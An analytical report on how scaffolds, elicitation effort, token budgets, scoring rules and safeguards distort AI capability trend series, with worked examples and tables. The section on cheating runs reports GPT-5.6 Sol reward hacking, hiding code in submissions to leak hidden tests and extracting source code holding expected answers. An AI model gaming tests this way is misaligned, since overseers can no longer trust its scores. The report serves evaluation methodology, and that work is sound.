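A common scaffold sometimes handicaps some models, but nobody can predict when. For a trend, the size of the handicap matters less than whether it changes. If every model loses half a doubling under the common scaffold, all the points are too low but the slope is correct. If developers train each new model more closely around their own tools, the loss grows, and the series will show slower progress than users experience.

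### Question-and-answer tests

Tests without tools leave less room for such differences. Epoch AI ran one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and compared the results with the developers' self-reported scores.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
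| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

No difference is statistically significant, and the developers' scores are 0.7 points higher on average. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The figure for Mistral Large comes from an outside tester whose result Mistral endorsed.

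With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison would not detect a discrepancy of 3 or 4 points in any one model. It also covers only one test and only each developer's best model. Larger discrepancies do happen, as the 10-point gap described earlier for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows, and the line-break rule in RedSage-Bench shows that a software fault can ruin a question-and-answer test too. Still, differences in set-up are a much smaller problem for a series of multiple-choice biology scores from several testers than for a series of hacking scores.

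Scores on a question-and-answer test don't depend on a scaffold as long as the model answers without tools. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology research, without search or bioinformatics tools. If a later tester adds those tools, the scores will depend on the scaffold, even though the questions are the same.

### Elicitation effort and the RE-Bench discrepancy

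Two testers can use the same type of scaffold and still get different scores because one worked harder on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports that, for the tests of autonomous research, staff studied the model's failures, rewrote the prompts to address them, tried different prompt lengths, and added techniques for self-reflection and external memory. For the cyber tests, they supplied a new tool that let the model manage several terminal sessions at once. This effort has no obvious unit, so testers can't enter it on a recording sheet as a number, as they can a token limit.

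The card also includes a well-known case in which testers got different results. Anthropic ran a modified set of four RE-Bench tasks, on which a good human solution scores 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post critical of developers' reports, its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests but had scored 0.51 when METR tested it on the same tasks.

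The difference between the testers is therefore ten times the difference between the models, and Anthropic describes the latter as within the noise. Plotting METR's score for the older model and Anthropic's for the newer one would make research ability appear to fall by half. Reversing the sources would produce a jump of similar size even if the models were equally good.

The post attributes the 0.30 gap to better elicitation by METR. Elicitation may explain most of the gap, but its share is unknown because the two protocols also differed in other ways. Anthropic modified the tasks and warned that differences in its infrastructure made the scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. The way of counting attempts may also matter, as it probably did when Google recalculated its own RE-Bench score.

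Later RE-Bench figures use another protocol. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's run logs, reports scores of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores are the share of attempts that passed. They can't extend a series that contains 0.21, 0.24 or 0.51, because those scores are positions on the scale from starting solution to human solution.

### How growing effort adds to the slope

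A disagreement between two testers at least leaves two numbers to compare. Elicitation that improves a little with every model is harder to notice. Suppose that measured ability, in doublings, is

$$y(t) = a + bt + ct$$

where $b$ is the yearly gain from better models and $c$ is the yearly gain from better elicitation. The fitted slope is $b + c$, and no amount of statistics on $y$ alone can separate the two.

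In the invented series below, a tester measures a new model every six months. With constant elicitation effort, the horizon doubles each time. In the other columns, better elicitation adds a quarter of a doubling per test, either from the start or only after the second test.

| Test | Same effort throughout | Effort grows from the start | Effort grows after the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
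| Second | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Third | 40 minutes | 57 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Fourth | 80 minutes | 135 minutes | 113 minutes |

When elicitation effort grows from the start, the measured doubling time is 4.8 months instead of 6. The points still lie on a straight line on a logarithmic chart, without the jump that a change of suite tends to leave, so the effect isn't visible. When effort starts to grow later, the measured doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.8 at that moment, and the chart shows an acceleration although the models improved at a constant rate.

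One measures $c$ by testing the same model with each new scaffold. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, did this with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source programming scaffold, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved. Later releases used almost twice as many tokens and tool calls as earlier ones, and some early releases did better than their successors.

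So scaffolds don't necessarily improve over time, and subtracting an assumed elicitation gain from every series would be wrong. But the study used one model and only 50 tasks, so it could have missed a gain of a few points. The developers of Qwen Code were also adding features for users, whereas an evaluator works directly on the failures that lower a test score. AISI gained nearly 10 percentage points in two weeks that way.

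Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that five popular scaffolds, including Codex, averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. The scaffold entry on a recording sheet therefore needs a version number, because "Codex" alone doesn't identify the release used, just as a product name doesn't identify a model checkpoint.

### What to do when the scaffold has changed

When a scaffold changes, the cleanest solution is to rerun the old models under the new one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that in February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, testing environment and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and removed all earlier results from its default chart. This avoids joining old and new scores as if they were comparable, but it shortens the series. Because all three changed at once, the retests can't show how much of the rise came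 from the scaffold.

Before relying on a new scaffold, a tester should check that it can reproduce a known score, because a bug in the scaffold can make a model look weaker than it is. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes such a check. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 with Codex through a testing framework called Harbor and reproduced the figures that OpenAI had reported.

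Another option is to give every model the same simple scaffold from the beginning. The SWE-bench team does this on its "Bash Only" leaderboard. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) welcomed the leaderboard partly because its scores don't come from developers. A simple command-line loop has few features that could favour one developer's models, and it is easier to keep unchanged for years. The oldest models in the series still have to be able to use it, or their scores will mostly reflect trouble with the tools.

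Results from a common scaffold reveal little about the most a model can do, so it is best to publish two series, one with the common scaffold and one with the best elicitation available for each model. Epoch AI now does something close to this on SWE-bench Verified, using a simple loop by default and also listing results with Claude Code and Codex. The gap between the two series measures how much elicitation adds for each model. If both series start to grow faster while the gap stays constant, better elicitation is an unlikely cause. If only the best-elicited series grows faster, the models may be improving no faster than before under fixed conditions, and the extra growth comes from scaffolds, effort, or models that make better use of both.

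If a developer has withdrawn a model, the tester can't rerun it with a new scaffold, but can measure the scaffold's effect on several models of similar ability that are still available and apply the full range of effects rather than the average. In METR's comparison on the old tasks, moving from Vivaria to Inspect changed the time horizon by between −0.62 and +0.43 doublings. A withdrawn model with a horizon of 20 minutes under Vivaria would therefore have a horizon of 13 to 27 minutes under Inspect. If a model released a year later has a horizon of 160 minutes under Inspect, the doubling time is between 3.3 and 4.7 months. Ignoring the change of software would give 4.0 months.

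Such a range shows how sensitive the conclusion is, but it isn't a strict bound. Five models are too few to reveal the largest possible effect, and the next one could behave like Qwen with Goose. But chance differences between runs widen the range, so the typical effect is probably smaller. If a claimed acceleration disappears somewhere within the range, the withdrawn model's score can't support it.

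Testers can avoid the problem in future by including a model with freely downloadable weights in every round, since no developer can withdraw it. They should run it on their own hardware or stay with one hosting company. Epoch AI found that the scores of all the open models it tested varied with the host, and that some hosts cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised.

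## Differences in token budget

Part of the difference in scores between scaffolds comes from how quickly they use their token budget. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared Codex with another scaffold, Terminus-2, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Extending the budget closed most of the gap between them. The reported gap therefore depends on the limit the tester chooses, as do gaps between models.

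### The capability curve

A capability curve shows a model's score at every token budget up to the largest one tested. To draw it, the tester runs each attempt under a generous limit and records $\kappa_i$, the number of tokens used by the time attempt $i$ first succeeds. The score at budget $B$ is the share of the $N$ attempts that had succeeded by then:

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le B)$$

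The term inside the sum is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded within $B$ tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of four attempts succeed, after 1, 4 and 30 million tokens, and the fourth has not succeeded by 50 million. The score is 25% at 2.5 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 2.5 million would publish 25% and have no evidence that two more attempts would have succeeded with a larger budget.

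Reading a low-budget score off a long run is valid only if the limit didn't affect the model's early behavior. METR (2026) points out that someone expecting to work for a week will choose a different strategy from someone expecting to work for a day. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* had no information about their token or cost budgets, so this problem doesn't arise there.

A fixed token cap affects long tasks first. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 289 tasks (78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks). This minimum rises roughly as $h^{\beta}$, where $h$ is the human completion time and $\beta$ is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it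 on a budget below 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed it with a cap of 2.5 million, regardless of ability.

The relationship is too loose to use for converting scores. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This rise is steeper than the exponent implies, since with an exponent of 1.0 an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, rather than a thousand times as many. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved. They therefore leave out long tasks that need more tokens than any tester allowed, which may make the exponent look smaller than it is.

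### Where the curves flatten

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, is the widest test of token budgets so far. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold, which used compaction and let the model submit answers repeatedly. The model received feedback on whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only confirmation that its answer had been saved in the rest.

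The table gives the average gain from raising a typical published budget to the tested budget. The last column shows that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
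| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the token budget grew by little more than a third, and the curves were still rising. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. By this rule, the curves for all six models had flattened on HealthBench, but none had on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened earlier than those for the newer models, though the test had only 12 problems.

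The other two benchmarks test hacking, and their results come from existing AISI data on a partly different set of models. All ten models were still improving on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. A flat curve on The Last Ones could mean that a model had reached the limit of its ability, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have done, or that it had already completed most of the attack, as Mythos Preview had.

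On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with feedback on whether the model's answers were right and 8.3 points without it. In both cases, a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. Matching budgets therefore probably matters more for a series of hacking scores than for one of written answers to biology questions. But scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which is also a question-and-answer test without tools, kept rising well past the usual budget, so it's safer to check whether the budget affects the biology scores too.

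The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it studied. The effect on a trend depends on whether newer models level off at a higher token count.

### How an equal cap can hide an acceleration

AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens on its narrow cyber suite, but the frontier trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The larger budget raises the frontier time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

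The slope depends on the budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Write $H(t,B)$ for the horizon of the best model at date $t$ with budget $B$, and $B_0$ for the low cap. A simple model is

$$\log_2 H(t,B) = a(t) + e(t)\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

where $a(t)$ is the log of the horizon at the low cap and $e(t)$ is the number of horizon doublings gained from each doubling of the budget. For AISI's frontier models, 20 times as many tokens gave a horizon 7 times as long, so $e$ is about 0.65. The rate of growth at budget $B$ is

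$$a'(t) + e'(t)\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

If $e$ stays the same from one model to the next, the second term is zero and every budget gives the same doubling time. The low cap then makes all the horizons too short but leaves the slope correct. If $e$ rises, the trend is steeper at larger budgets, and a series measured at the low cap does not show this difference, even though every model had the same limit.

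The low cap can even turn an acceleration into steady growth, as in this invented series with a new model every six months.

| Model | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Doublings gained from a larger budget | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes |
| Second | 30 minutes | 1 | 1 hour |
| Third | 1 hour | 1.5 | 2.8 hours |
| Fourth | 2 hours | 2.5 | 11.3 hours |

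The doubling time stays at 6 months under the low token cap but falls from 6 months to 4 and then to 3 at the larger budget.

AISI found that the high-budget series rose faster than the low-cap one. If newer models had improved only by doing the same work with fewer tokens, the low-cap series would have risen at least as fast, because saving tokens helps most where they are scarce. Comparing models task by task, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer ones solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed but used fewer tokens on only four. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on five of the six. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

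The 60% is a rough figure. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Near-perfect success rates, the reason for the low cap, also make the horizon hard to estimate. AISI's mid-2026 estimates use a penalised curve fit, which can still give a finite horizon, but the result then depends partly on the penalty.

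The scaffold may also suit newer models better. In an earlier experiment with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models released before November 2025 gained less from large budgets than newer ones, but it couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the scaffold and how much from the models. If a better scaffold would have let the older models use their tokens productively, part of the extra slope comes from the scaffold.

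AISI promised a further paper on how these curves change between generations, which might settle some of this, but its blog had not listed the paper by late November 2026. Until it appears, the exponent and the share of tasks on which newer models do worse are based on brief notes in a blog post.

### Reconciling 4.7 months with 40 to 50 days

The doubling times for the two budgets come from The Decoder, because AISI's published text gives only the change in slope. AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months (about 143 days) also used the 2.5 million token cap, so a difference in budget can't explain why that estimate is so much longer than 67 to 91 days.

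| Estimate | Token budget | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.5 million | Frontier models from late 2024 to February 2026 | 143 days |
| Mid-2026, low budget | 2.5 million | Frontier models of the past year | 67–91 days |
| Mid-2026, high budget | 50 million | Frontier models of the past year | 40–50 days |

The February estimate includes the slower progress of late 2024 and early 2025. It leaves out Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both performed far above the trend. The later estimates start in mid-2025, and The Decoder lists GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 among the models on AISI's chart. The estimate therefore fell from 143 days to between 67 and 91 days mainly because the dates and models changed, although AISI may also have changed its curve fitting.

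Only the last two rows show the effect of tokens. Someone who put 143 days next to 40 to 50 days would conclude that a larger budget makes the trend about three times as steep, when AISI puts the increase at 60%. (The ends of The Decoder's ranges imply 68% and 82%. The article doesn't say what the ranges represent.)

The low-budget figures also allow a check on the mechanism. A doubling time of 67 to 91 days is 4.0 to 5.4 doublings a year, so a trend 60% steeper gains an extra 2.4 to 3.3 doublings a year. The gap between the two budgets at the frontier is now 2.8 doublings, so the fitted lines imply that a year earlier, the extra 47.5 million tokens made almost no difference to the best models' horizons. This roughly matches AISI's account that many models used to level off quickly. But in its experiment with Irregular, AISI found substantial gains for older models too, so the fitted lines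 probably exaggerate the change. The lines also cover a single year and few models, and AISI said in May that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were part of a new trend or an isolated jump.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one long attempt or ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's largest budget, scoring the ten short attempts by pass@10. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, ten short attempts scored higher than one long attempt only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

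Newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A series based only on split budgets could therefore understate recent progress.

Long runs also have problems. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that declared their work optimal and then stopped, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help because they resumed the conversation in which they had decided to stop. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but past a certain point they gained less from a longer session than they would have from independent new attempts. The paper uses this point to set the number and length of sessions.

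The best way to divide a budget varies by model and task. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark on making AI infrastructure run faster, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 equal amounts of computing time on six tasks, either as one long run or as two or four shorter ones. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with it on three and with shorter runs on the other three. In a larger set of runs, the leader halfway through the budget was different from the leader at the end on three tasks.

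If several attempts share a total budget, the recording sheet should therefore give their number as well as the tokens per attempt.

### Tokens, money or a share of human cost

Evaluators can set equal budgets in tokens, in money, or as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. *Stateless Language Agents* argues for tokens over hours because running time also depends on the speed of the servers and the grading software, and several agents working in parallel can use far more tokens in an hour than one. A token budget also stays the same when prices change, so it suits a fixed-protocol series.

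The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI estimates that an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At Opus's price, 1.19 dollars would buy only about 1.4 million tokens. An actor-budget series should therefore match spending rather than tokens, and include any other costs of the attempt.

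AISI and Irregular propose choosing a token budget by its cost per success. At a very low budget, nearly every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. Raising the budget lowers this cost until most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway, and then it rises again. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for an actor who can retry. That budget may differ between models, so a tester who sets it separately for each model no longer has a fixed protocol.

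*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for looking at a model's cost as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the money, that fraction stays the same, and such gains can continue without making AI uneconomic. Gains that come from spending a larger fraction can't continue indefinitely, because hiring a person eventually becomes cheaper.

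By this measure, a fixed token cap becomes tighter as tasks get longer. At 85 cents per million tokens, the Opus price above, 2.5 million tokens cost about 2 dollars. If an expert charges 100 dollars an hour, those tokens cost 8% of what the expert would charge for a 16-minute task, but only 0.2% for a 12-hour one. A tester who allowed 8% of the human cost on every task would spend up to 96 dollars on each attempt at the 12-hour task.

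The post assumes that cost at first rises in proportion to task length and that returns diminish later. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that early returns look better than proportional, and estimated by eye that some models' horizons grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. AISI's frontier models were well past any such stage between 2.5 and 50 million tokens, since their horizons grew more slowly than their budgets.

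Matching token budgets by human cost is useful for judging whether AI progress can continue at a reasonable price. It is less useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may be unable to hire an expert at any price. It also requires a reliable estimate of how long each task takes a human, and evaluators have few such estimates for the longest tasks.

### Building the series

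The first step is to find the largest token budget that every model in the series had, and read each model's score off its capability curve at that budget. If old models ran with 2.5 million tokens and new ones with 50 million, the new runs include scores at 2.5 million, but the old models have no scores beyond that.

If the tester published only the final score for the new model, one can still put an upper bound on the progress. Extra tokens can't lower a score on a curve of this kind, so splicing the old low-budget score directly to the new high-budget score shows at least as much progress as comparing the models at either budget would.

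Mixing token budgets can greatly exaggerate progress. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or 10 months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus estimates for the period since 2024. Adding the 10.5-hour result to a series measured at 2 million tokens would make the larger budget look like a sudden gain of 10 months' progress.

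The next step is to check whether each curve is still rising at its largest token budget. McFadyen and colleagues' rule is a reasonable starting point for this check. Scores from curves that are still rising are lower bounds and should be marked as such on the chart. If only the newest models' scores are lower bounds, the slope of the trend is probably an underestimate too. If the older models' curves are also still rising, the direction of the error in the slope is unknown.

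If the tester recorded the point at which each attempt succeeded, they can publish the series at two or more token budgets, with a doubling time for each, without extra runs. If the doubling times agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of budget within that range. If they differ as much as AISI's do, any claim about the pace of progress has to include the budget.

AISI's low cap is still useful in such a series. It keeps horizons measurable, allows comparison with old models that developers have since withdrawn, and saves money. Runs with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of its 96 tasks would cost nearly $10,000 per model. Sometimes the cap also doesn't affect the conclusion. When AISI matched open models with the closed models closest to them in ability, it found the same matches at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million.

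But a low cap only delays the need for harder tasks. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Lowering the cap again would make these models fail more often, but the series would then measure how few tokens a model needs for tasks it can already solve. AISI needs longer tasks to measure how much more the models can do, and it says it is developing tougher evaluations.

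## Differences in scoring rules and curve fitting

Two testers can give a model the same tasks, scaffold and token budget, record identical runs, and still publish different scores. They may disagree about which runs succeeded, or fit different curves to the same successes and failures. These differences are easier to correct than differences in scaffold or token budget, because rescoring old runs doesn't require access to the model.

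### Runs in which the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers from one set of runs. METR counts reward hacks and strategies that the task forbids as cheating, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

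| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top and bottom rows differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-run trend that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models. That is reasonable for a risk assessment, but someone building a series to measure the trend can't use the trend to choose among the three figures.

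Each way of scoring cheating runs assumes something about how the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which four succeed honestly, two fail honestly and four involve cheating. Its score is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 67% if the tester drops them. Without cheating, it would have scored between 40% and 80%. Dropping the runs assumes that the model would have succeeded on them at the same rate as on the others. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, this mostly removes attempts that would have failed, which makes the score too high. Dropping cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

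A fixed-protocol series should count cheating as failure, as METR's standard rule does. The score then measures the ability to solve tasks as set, although it will be too low for a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success would measure skill at finding flaws in one suite, and the score would drop once the tester fixed them.

A best-so-far series needs the same rule, or the record would go to whoever ran the test that was easiest to cheat on. But METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a tester can clarify the rules, rerun the model and keep the higher of the scores earned without cheating.

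For an actor-budget series, it matters whether a trick that passes the test would also work outside it. A program that passes only because the model has seen the tests is useless to someone who wants working software, but an attacker can use any weakness that lets them in. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 869 known software vulnerabilities into working exploits, and they sometimes break in through a flaw other than the one supplied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 counts only exploits that use the intended flaw. This is the right rule for measuring how well models exploit a given flaw, but it understates what an attacker could do.

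Under any of these rules, the score also depends on how much cheating testers catch. If testers get better at spotting it, scores fall without any change in the models. If newer models cheat more and testers miss it, progress looks faster than it is. The recording sheet should therefore describe how testers looked for cheating and give the number of runs affected.

### Refusals and safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and runs without the relevant safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

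Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports results on ExploitBench, where a model tries to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and can earn up to 16 flags for each. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 earned 10.75 flags on average, and Opus 4.8 earned 5.56. With safeguards on, classifiers triggered on 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5's cyber performance as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and publishes no separate cyber scores for it. A chart that used Fable 5 would show almost no progress since Opus 4.8, while one that used Mythos 5 would show the score nearly doubling.

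Outside testers had access only to Fable 5 and had to decide how to score blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two scores on GPQA Diamond, the general science test. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, so counting refusals as failures on a test of those subjects would measure little except how often the classifiers block questions.

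The software used to reach the model also affected the result. When a classifier blocked a task, Claude Code automatically switched to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log, while the API returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback. A tester who used Claude Code and didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Leaving out the blocked tasks avoids this error but changes the mix of subjects in the task set, because the classifiers block tasks by subject.

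The "safeguards on" condition also changes between models. The classifiers on Claude Opus 5 cover the same kinds of request as those on Fable 5, except that Opus 5's let users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic made the same exception for Fable 5.1. On a test of finding vulnerabilities in source code, scores measured with safeguards on could therefore rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 just because Anthropic relaxed a filter.

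A fixed-protocol series that measures what models can do should use scores obtained with safeguards off. An actor-budget series should use scores from the version the actor can reach, which for a member of the public has safeguards on. If the actor could feasibly get around those safeguards, the series should add the cost of doing so.

Testing without safeguards can also make scores differ. For its biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic ran several snapshots and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, then reported the highest score on each test. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability, but it has the same upward bias as a best-so-far series. To fit a trend line, an analyst needs either the number of snapshots or the final snapshot's score.

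### Multiple choice and open answers

Biology tests often keep their name when a developer changes the answer format. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, asks models to find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Google reported ProtocolQA as part of the multiple-choice LAB-Bench, but OpenAI had converted it to open-ended answers. Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for explaining the change clearly, but OpenAI's score for o3 can't be plotted on the same line as the other two companies' scores.

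Part of the difference comes from guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share $q$ of the questions and guesses at random among $c$ options on the rest, its score is

$$s = q + \frac{1-q}{c} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad q = \frac{s - 1/c}{1 - 1/c}$$

Random guessing scores 25% on average on multiple-choice questions with four options. This floor inflates the scores of weak models and shrinks every gain by a quarter. When a model's score doubles from 30% to 60%, the share of questions it can answer without guessing rises from about 7% to 47%.

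Suppose an old model scores 60% on the multiple-choice version and a new one scores 55% on the open version. The published scores fall by 5 points, but after the correction for guessing the old model has 47% and the new one is 8 points ahead. The true gain is probably larger, because the formula doesn't account for how a list of options also helps a model recognise the right answer or rule out wrong ones. To measure the whole effect of the format, a tester has to give the same model both versions. Anyone linking multiple-choice scores on the logit scale should subtract the guessing floor first, since that scale assumes that the weakest models score close to zero.

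### All-correct marking and partial credit

On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 59% on the single-answer version and 44% on the harder one. Fifteen months after OpenAI published the 59%, Anthropic published a score of 0.59 for Claude Opus 5. This appears to be a score on the harder version, because Anthropic compares it with the expert average of 0.221, which comes from that version. Plotting 59% and 0.59 together would therefore show no progress. On the harder version, Claude Opus 5 scored about 15 points higher than o3, though differences in set-up between testers may account for some of the gap.

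The expert average has caused a similar mismatch. Reed and colleagues presented it alongside Google's single-answer scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro to help readers interpret the scores, but warned that the experts had taken the harder test.

A tester can mark the harder version by giving credit only if every answer is right, or by giving partial credit for each statement judged correctly. In the invented example below, every question has five statements, and the model judges each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others.

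| Model | Partial credit | Gain | All correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | | 8% | |
| Second | 70% | +10 | 17% | +9 |
| Third | 80% | +10 | 33% | +16 |
| Fourth | 90% | +10 | 59% | +26 |

The answers are the same in both columns, but progress is steady under partial credit and accelerates under all-correct marking. An advantage of all-correct marking is that guessing earns a much lower score, 3% here compared with 50% under partial credit. Readers can't calculate either score from the other without assumptions like those in the example, but they can calculate both if the tester publishes the model's answer to each statement.

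### Changes in graders and metrics

When written answers are graded with a marking scheme, a change in a model's style can change its score. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Claude Mythos Preview's 0.81 and Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for notable capability. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that often leave out small steps that earn points, rather than to lower capability. This is plausible, since Mythos 5 matched or beat Mythos Preview on most of the other tests. But a developer has an interest in such explanations, and readers could check this one only if Anthropic published the answers and the marking scheme.

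In Anthropic's ExploitGym results, the model under test also judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. Experts audited some runs to validate this kind of check, but each model still has a different grader, so part of any difference between two models' scores could come from how strictly each one judges. Using the same fixed judge for every model would remove this problem, as long as the tester keeps that judge available.

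Testers also change which metrics they report. For a task in designing RNA sequences, Anthropic added two metrics because they better showed differences between its latest models. Metrics chosen for that reason are likely to show more progress among recent models than metrics chosen in advance. Anthropic kept the old metrics for its thresholds, so an existing series can continue with them.

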